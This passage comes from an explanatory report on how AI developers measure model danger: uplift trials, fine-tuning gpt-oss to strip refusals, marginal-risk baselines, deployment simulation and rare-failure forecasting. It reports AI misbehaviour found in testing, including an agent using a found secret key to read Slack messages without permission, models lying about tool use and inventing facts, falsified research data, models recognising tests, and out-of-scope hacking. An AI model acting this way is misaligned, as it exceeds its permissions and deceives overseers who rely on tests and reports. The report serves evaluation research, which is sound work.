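Their medical example is weaker. They cite a study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. But in the study, *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025), the chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, reports that the company had 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluate 307,038 calls with its own AI agent. The agent handles tasks such as patient education and follow-up rather than diagnosis. This sounds more like a large test than observation of ordinary patients. The share of correct medical advice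 rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the latest, so the company presents the study as a success for testing.

The study illustrates why sample size matters. In one version, about 0.1% of the advice raised concerns about severe harm. A developer that checked 500 answers from a system with that error rate would have a 61% chance of seeing no such error.

The gap also arises because people don't use models the way a benchmark does. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up on complex coding tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. Testing the model alone could not have shown this, because the researchers had to watch people work with and without AI. The figure is now out of date, since today's agents are far better than the ones in that experiment.

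### Trials with human participants

Safety researchers call an increase in what people can do with access to AI *uplift*. To measure it, they randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group a model, and set both the same task. Because assignment is random, the groups differ in talent and experience only by chance, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term "uplift" because it implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

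Access to language models makes novices much more accurate on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that it raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.4.

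Work in a physical laboratory has given a less clear result. In the 2025 trial of 153 novices, only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. But they had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the tasks turned out to be too hard for a trial of that size.

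A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Because so few people succeeded, this trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant effect about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. A developer that had considered these two possibilities equally likely should lower its probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40% after seeing the null result. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation gives 22%.

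Smaller trials provide even weaker evidence. Before this one, publicly reported laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. If five novices use a model and none succeeds, their real chance of success could be as high as 45%.

Besides counting the nine people who finished, Hong and colleagues compared the groups' progress on individual steps and tasks. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it is reasonable evidence against a very large average effect from the models of that time.

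The trial's results also depended on elicitation, in this case on how well amateurs with four hours of training used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. But on the one task with enough data to check, the heaviest users were no more successful than the rest, so more use alone might not have helped.

A reanalysis casts doubt on the common view that the null result shows laboratory work requires a practical skill that text cannot teach. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting any hands-on work. The original analysis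 counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several sets and then used the wrong one.

Only 29 people had both the right materials and a method that could work, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given bad advice about which materials and method to use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The 29 may have been the most capable participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 trial has probably become less reassuring with each new generation of models.

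Trials like this are also too slow to inform most individual releases. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the participants were working. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. They could once rely on benchmarks, because a model that did much worse than experts on biology questions was unlikely to be much help to a terrorist. Models now beat most experts on these questions, so the benchmarks can no longer rule out that a model would be much help, but a high score doesn't show that it would be.

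METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the results of the faster tests mean. The developer would rely on the faster tests for each release in between. This is sensible for a service whose safeguards the company can tighten if the next trial gives a worrying result. It does not work for open weights. METR acknowledges this in general terms by limiting the proposal to releases that are reversible to a meaningful degree.

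Novices are also only one group of possible attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more, since they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, partly because experts are difficult to recruit and partly because success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before.

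A large effect in a future trial might mean a smaller increase in real-world risk. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold increase in novices' success, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to remain, such as the difficulty of getting materials and a lack of desire to cause an outbreak.

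### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI would not be able to tighten the safeguards on gpt-oss after publishing its weights, so it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which was of limited value because an attacker can train a model to stop refusing.

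Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to do better at biology using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

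OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach OpenAI's High capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

On the first question, OpenAI compared both versions with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test and barely improved on the original gpt-oss. Most of its failures were general, such as managing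 time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and practice at hacking did little to fix them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

For the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The specially trained version of gpt-oss generally scored highest, and beat DeepSeek R1 with a browser by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. They concluded that the release would add at most a little to the biological abilities available to the public, and OpenAI published the weights.

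This was a much better test than counting refusals, because Wallace and colleagues tested something close to what an attacker would have and made a serious effort to make it dangerous. They did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those. That error makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, which is safer than making it look like a smaller one.

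Other limitations may have led the tests to understate the risk. The training data were fairly small and the scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might get further. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The answer to the first question also depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. If that judgement was too generous, finding that gpt-oss was no better than o3 would be much less reassuring. The tests also used 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available in 2027, when people may have better ones.

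### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI's second question was about *marginal risk*, which is how much a release changes risk compared with some baseline, such as a world with only the models already available. This idea prevents the common mistake of blaming a model for harm that people could do just as easily without it. A model adds very little risk by explaining something that is already in any library textbook. Marginal risk also depends on existing defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of email filters, which can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

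The size of the baseline also matters when people express marginal risk as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, and recommends stating the increase in absolute terms.

But developers do not agree on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or with competitors' models. The choice of baseline can determine how risky a model appears. If Lathe breaks into 9 of the 20 test systems, that may look alarming compared with what an attacker can do without AI, but unremarkable compared with a rival's agent that breaks into 8.

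The problem gets worse when every developer uses the latest release as its baseline. Suppose the best agent that anyone can download breaks into 3 of the 20 systems. A company publishes one that breaks into 4, and says truthfully that it adds little to what is already available. A competitor then publishes one that breaks into 5, with the same justification. After seven such releases, the best available agent breaks into 10, the level at which Lathe's developer would have started to worry, even though each company approved only a small increase. NASA made a similar mistake with the shuttle's seals when it compared the damage from each flight with the damage from the previous one.

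*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this approach a "slippery slope" and objects particularly to its use for open weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that the approach can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Wallace and colleagues recognize the problem in their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of open releases reaches dangerous levels without a clear jump in risk from any one of them.

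Companies may even count releases that have not happened yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how companies could each act recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. Even if every company were right about the others, the result would be worse than if they had all held back.

A fixed baseline would avoid the drift. Developers could compare each new model with what people could do without AI, or with the models available on an agreed date, so seven small steps would count as one large one. But this would cause more false alarms, and developers might withhold models that add little to what anyone can already download.

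Marginal risk is therefore still the right measure of what one company's release changes, provided the company estimates it honestly, but it doesn't show whether the total risk from all releases is tolerable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny an open model needs, with the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed the best closed ones. This catches a sudden jump in capability by one open developer. It would do much less about closed and open models improving steadily together, because no single company controls the total risk, and several developers or a government would have to enforce a limit on it.

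## Predicting how often a model will misbehave in use

Besides testing what Lathe can do, its developer has to predict what it will do, and how often, once customers use it for ordinary work. Most safety tests predict this poorly because developers fill them with hard cases. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 gave unacceptable answers to 29% of the harassment prompts, but produced harassment in about 70 of every 100,000 replies (0.07%) in ordinary use of ChatGPT. A very good score can also be misleading. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the prompts about non-violent crime rounded to zero, but it helped with such crimes in 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

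A developer can instead use test results to make a forecast. It might predict that Lathe will use a password without permission in 5 of every 100,000 tasks, then count how often this happens after release. A developer that does this for every model will gradually learn how accurate its predictions are.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, tested a way of making such forecasts called deployment simulation. The developer replays past conversations with the new model in place of the old one. If Lathe's developer were about to release a successor, Lathe 2, it would proceed like this:

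1. It draws a random sample of messages that customers recently sent to Lathe. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes everything after it.
2. Lathe 2 writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any important discoveries to its list and fixes a way of measuring each item. OpenAI's measures are written instructions that tell another AI model how to grade a reply.
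5. The graders count each kind of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the developer records these rates as its forecasts.
6. If the developer releases Lathe 2, the same graders go through real conversations with it, and the developer compares the rates with its forecasts.

The audit matters because a developer can't count a fault it hasn't thought of, as when OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy. The measures have to stay fixed, or a change in the rate might come from the grader rather than the model.

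Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and other companies' software built on OpenAI's models, so their main results apply to ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, eleven of which were forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

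### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. OpenAI had hard prompts for nine of the 20 kinds, so three changes of model gave 27 cases for comparing the two methods. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

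The advantage is smaller than these percentages suggest. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. A developer may reasonably care most about large changes, but it doesn't know beforehand which changes will be large, so it can't expect to be right 92% of the time. Three of the hard prompts' six mistakes on large changes also came from extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the method predicted no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7.

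Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
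|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Knowingly inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools, which includes inventing search results, more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by more than 80%, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

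Anyone can make a forecast without a simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. To compare the two methods, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of real replies checked, K is the number that contained the misbehaviour, and p is the forecast rate. The penalty is large when the forecast made the real outcome look very unlikely. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it did no better on average. The average depends heavily on the most common kinds. If the comparison had left out invented facts, the simulation would have come out ahead.

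Assuming no change was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. It therefore seems most useful as a warning of large changes, though it also predicts some that do not happen. OpenAI points out that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted increase is real or comes from the simulation. A developer that delayed a release because of every predicted increase would delay some releases unnecessarily.

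Williams and colleagues filed a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed a second set after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The first set did slightly worse than assuming no change. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures it had used for comparison, and correcting each one made its own method look worse. The team's openness about this makes its other results easier to trust, but the method still needs a test on forecasts that nobody revises after release.

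### Where the errors came from

A simulation can predict the wrong rate because it reproduces the service badly or because people's conversations change. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and had it replay its own conversations. The conversations were the same, so any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated conditions. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed how much the change in conversations mattered.

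The largest errors came mainly from flaws in the simulated conditions. Without these flaws, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, and has since fixed this. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its software much more easily than it can predict what customers will ask.

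But the 2.5-fold figure comes from models that people used in much the same way. If Lathe 2 could run a company's whole computer network, customers would give it jobs that they had never given Lathe. Old conversations would contain few of these jobs, so the forecast could be much less accurate. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates also varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore help, but OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so the cause of the variation is unclear.

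The simulation also covers only one reply. Lathe 2 would continue a conversation in which Lathe had written all the earlier replies, so the developer would not see how Lathe 2's own habits built up over 50 messages. In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve its forecasts. These results suggest that simulating only one reply makes estimates of common misbehaviour little worse, but they are weaker evidence about harms that develop only in very long conversations.

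A forecast can also match the rate measured after release when both are wrong. If a grader misses half of a model's lies both in the simulation and after release, the two measured rates will agree, but each will be about half the true rate. Several of OpenAI's measures rely on graders reading the model's written reasoning. For example, a claim counts as a knowingly invented fact only if the reasoning indicates that the claim is false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning. That change could lower the measured rates even if the model's behaviour did not improve.

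### Forecasts from public data

People outside a company rarely have its customers' conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection called WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between volunteers and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The volunteers got free access in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

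The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

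An outsider using this method could probably notice if a company's published rate were ten times too low, but could not reliably tell whether a new model was slightly better than the last one. The method may work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI, because the WildChat conversations were with ChatGPT.

### Simulating an agent's work

Agents are harder to simulate because they act as well as talk. If the developer let Lathe 2 replay old tasks with real tools, it might delete a customer's files, which is the sort of harm the test is supposed to predict. With crude imitation tools, Lathe 2 might behave differently than it would in real work.

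Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge, also an AI model, was shown the real continuation of a task beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

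OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It had Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, a fall of 53%. Because these counts are small, the real fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, assuming the cases are independent.

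In one of Astra's cases, the user had asked why some notifications arrived twice. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. This resembles Lathe's use of the password it found. Astra misbehaved less than Sol overall but searched for passwords and keys more often, which a developer that looked only at the total would miss.

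A lower rate does not guarantee less harm, because people will give a better agent more work. If OpenAI's employees gave Astra three times as many tasks as they had given Sol, the number of serious incidents would rise by about 40% even though the rate had roughly halved. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so it treats the result mainly as evidence about internal deployment.

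### Models that recognise tests

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in the simulation as it would in use. This assumption may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested. If Lathe 2 asks before using passwords only when it recognises a test, its developer will underestimate how often it will misbehave in use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking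 for help with schoolwork. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it thought about this while working. The team therefore also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested. GPT-5.2 wrote this in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in different groups of alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so the share of tests GPT-5.2 noticed unprompted is probably between the share in which it wrote this and nearly 100%.

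Anthropic's 2025 work on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives better evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. Either way, the model would misbehave more often in use than the tests suggested.

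Counting a model's comments about tests is a crude measure. Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and different wording, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Later in 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It attributed this change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

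OpenAI's newer models seem to recognise tests more often. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The original work came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater suspicion in general. Still, the simulation was probably less convincing to Astra than the replayed chats had been to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or Sol voiced suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's improvement, though suspicion that did not appear in its reasoning might.

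GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed still more signs of awareness that it was being tested, according to OpenAI's report (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested Astra for three days before its release. The lab found that the model voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

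Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra also scored below its ability on some biology tests because it recognised them as tests. Its scores on some of OpenAI's tests fell slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He may be right, but different tests often give conflicting results for ordinary reasons, and a third group, SecureBio, found both gains and losses.

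Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which an internet connection seemed to have been left open by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the whole situation might be simulated, as it was. If it attacks only when it correctly believes nothing real is at stake, the test exaggerates the danger. But other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions, so a developer could not safely dismiss the result.

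### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even a perfect simulation that the model did not recognise as a test would miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling a billion messages a day would see the behaviour 5,000 times a day.

Suppose Lathe 2's developer replays n independent conversations and finds no failures. The 3/n rule of thumb from capability tests then gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, would be 5%. For a million conversations, it is about 3 in a million, so at a billion conversations a day, the result is compatible with anything from no failures to about 3,000 a day. 3,000 failures a day might be acceptable if each is a rude remark, but not if each is usable help with a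 biological weapon.

If Lathe 2 fails once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). The developer would probably see no failures before release, and then about 100 a day at a billion conversations a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one beforehand, the developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations.

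Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data, because an auditor may not recognise a pattern from one odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. There is little evidence for the assumption. The team's check showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common, and the team knew about it before running the check.

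The limit of 3 in a million depends on the conversations being independent. Suppose the million conversations came from 10,000 customers with 100 each, and a fault depends entirely on how a customer has set up Lathe 2. The developer has then tested only 10,000 independent cases. Up to 3 in 10,000 customers could have the fault in all their conversations, which is a hundred times the original limit.

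Graders make mistakes too. A grader that misses half of all failures raises the upper limit from 3 to 6 in a million. One that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would produce about 100 false flags in a million conversations, and someone would have to read them all to find what might be a single real failure.

Measuring misbehaviour takes more test runs as models improve. In one of Apollo's tests, the model could falsify data while helping with simulated research on AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to reveal the problem. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run the test only 100 times with Astra, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

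### Making rare failures easier to see

A developer can avoid replaying 30 million conversations by making failures more common and then correcting for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this by altering the activity inside a model to create a less safe version of it. They sample replies from the unsafe version and give each harmful reply a weight:

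weight = probability of the reply from the real model / probability of the same reply from the unsafe version

The average of these weights, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the real model would give a harmful reply to that request. Suppose the unsafe version of Lathe 2 gives harmful replies in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and each of those replies is 10,000 times less likely to come from the real Lathe 2. From only 1,000 samples, the developer can estimate a rate of 2% divided by 10,000, or 2 in a million.

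The estimate is poor if the two versions fail in different ways, because the sample will probably miss a harmful reply that the real model sometimes gives but the unsafe version almost never does. The method also estimates the risk only for a particular request, so the developer still has to decide which requests to test. At least two more methods appeared in the autumn of 2026, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*.

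### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, addresses the variety of requests a model receives. Its method relies on variation in a model's replies to the same request, which means that a model may refuse a request a thousand times and comply on the next attempt. Each request therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will contain the unwanted behaviour. A test that takes one reply per request records only whether the behaviour occurred, while measuring the probabilities also shows how close the model came to failing.

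Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. To predict how fast it will rise, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A request scores higher when the model is more likely to misbehave in response to it. The researchers assume that the extreme scores follow a common statistical pattern, a Gumbel tail. If so, every tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the highest score by about the same amount. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

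As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 requests to Lathe 2 produces a failure once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. If p is the probability of failure per attempt, −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. It should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should then produce a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer that sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures and no sign of this trend.

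A developer can use the same line to estimate how many requests would exceed a chosen level of risk and how likely it is that at least one request will succeed. That likelihood can be high even if each request looks safe, because tiny chances add up over millions of requests.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically written requests for each. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

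The average error corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the forecasts still differed from the true values by less than 2 percentage points on average. Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

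The team also tried the method on behaviour nobody had asked for. It wrote 100,000 system prompts giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The forecasts of the highest chance of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

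The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, for example from 100 requests to 100,000. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion would span six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but could not check this, and a line fitted to ten points can be badly wrong at such a distance. In a related experiment, their forecasts were slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with distance. If this holds more generally, very long forecasts would tend to produce false alarms.

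The method also assumes that requests after release will resemble those in the test. This may be roughly true of honest customers, and a developer can update its forecast from real traffic as their habits change. It is much less likely to be true of attackers, who study a model's refusals and change their requests until one works. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts are when requests change in this way.

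## Deciding when danger cannot be ruled out

After all its tests and forecasts, a developer will still be unsure how dangerous its model is, and it has to decide anyway. The simplest rule is to compare the expected loss with the benefit. If p is the probability that the release causes a disaster, H is the size of the harm and B is the benefit, the developer should release the model only if

p × H < B

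which means that p has to be below B / H. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, the probability has to be below 1 in 1,000.

Tests may be unable to show this. A chatbot that gives 3,000 independent replies without a failure probably fails less than once in 1,000 replies. But p is the probability that a whole release ends in disaster, and nobody can release Lathe 3,000 times to measure it. The developer has to estimate p from an argument instead. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of disaster if it is, the risk is at least 1 in 500.

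### Releasing, restricting or waiting

A developer usually has options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. Suppose a company has built a model called Lathe. It could sell Lathe to anyone, or only to customers whose identity it has checked and whose use it monitors. Restricting sales would lose the company some honest customers but make a disaster costing $20 billion much less likely.

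| Choice | Benefit | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to anyone | $400 million | 5% | $1,000 million | −$600 million |
| Sell to checked customers, with monitoring | $300 million | 1% | $200 million | $100 million |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company could also wait and test the safeguards. Suppose the 1% is an average of two possibilities that the company considers equally likely: either the safeguards work and the risk is 0.2%, or they have a flaw and the risk is 1.8%. The restricted release is worth $260 million if they work and loses $60 million if they don't. A test that showed which is true would let the company cancel the release in the bad case. Avoiding a $60 million loss half the time is worth $30 million on average, so the company should wait for the result if the delay costs less than that.

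These sums include everyone's gains and losses, but a company may count only its own. If Lathe's developer would earn $100 million of the $400 million benefit and pay for $1 billion of the $20 billion disaster, it would expect to profit from the unrestricted release at any risk below 10%, while the limit for society as a whole is 2%. A company could therefore estimate p perfectly, apply the rule to its own gains and losses, and still make a release whose expected harm to society exceeds its benefit.

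### Who has to prove what

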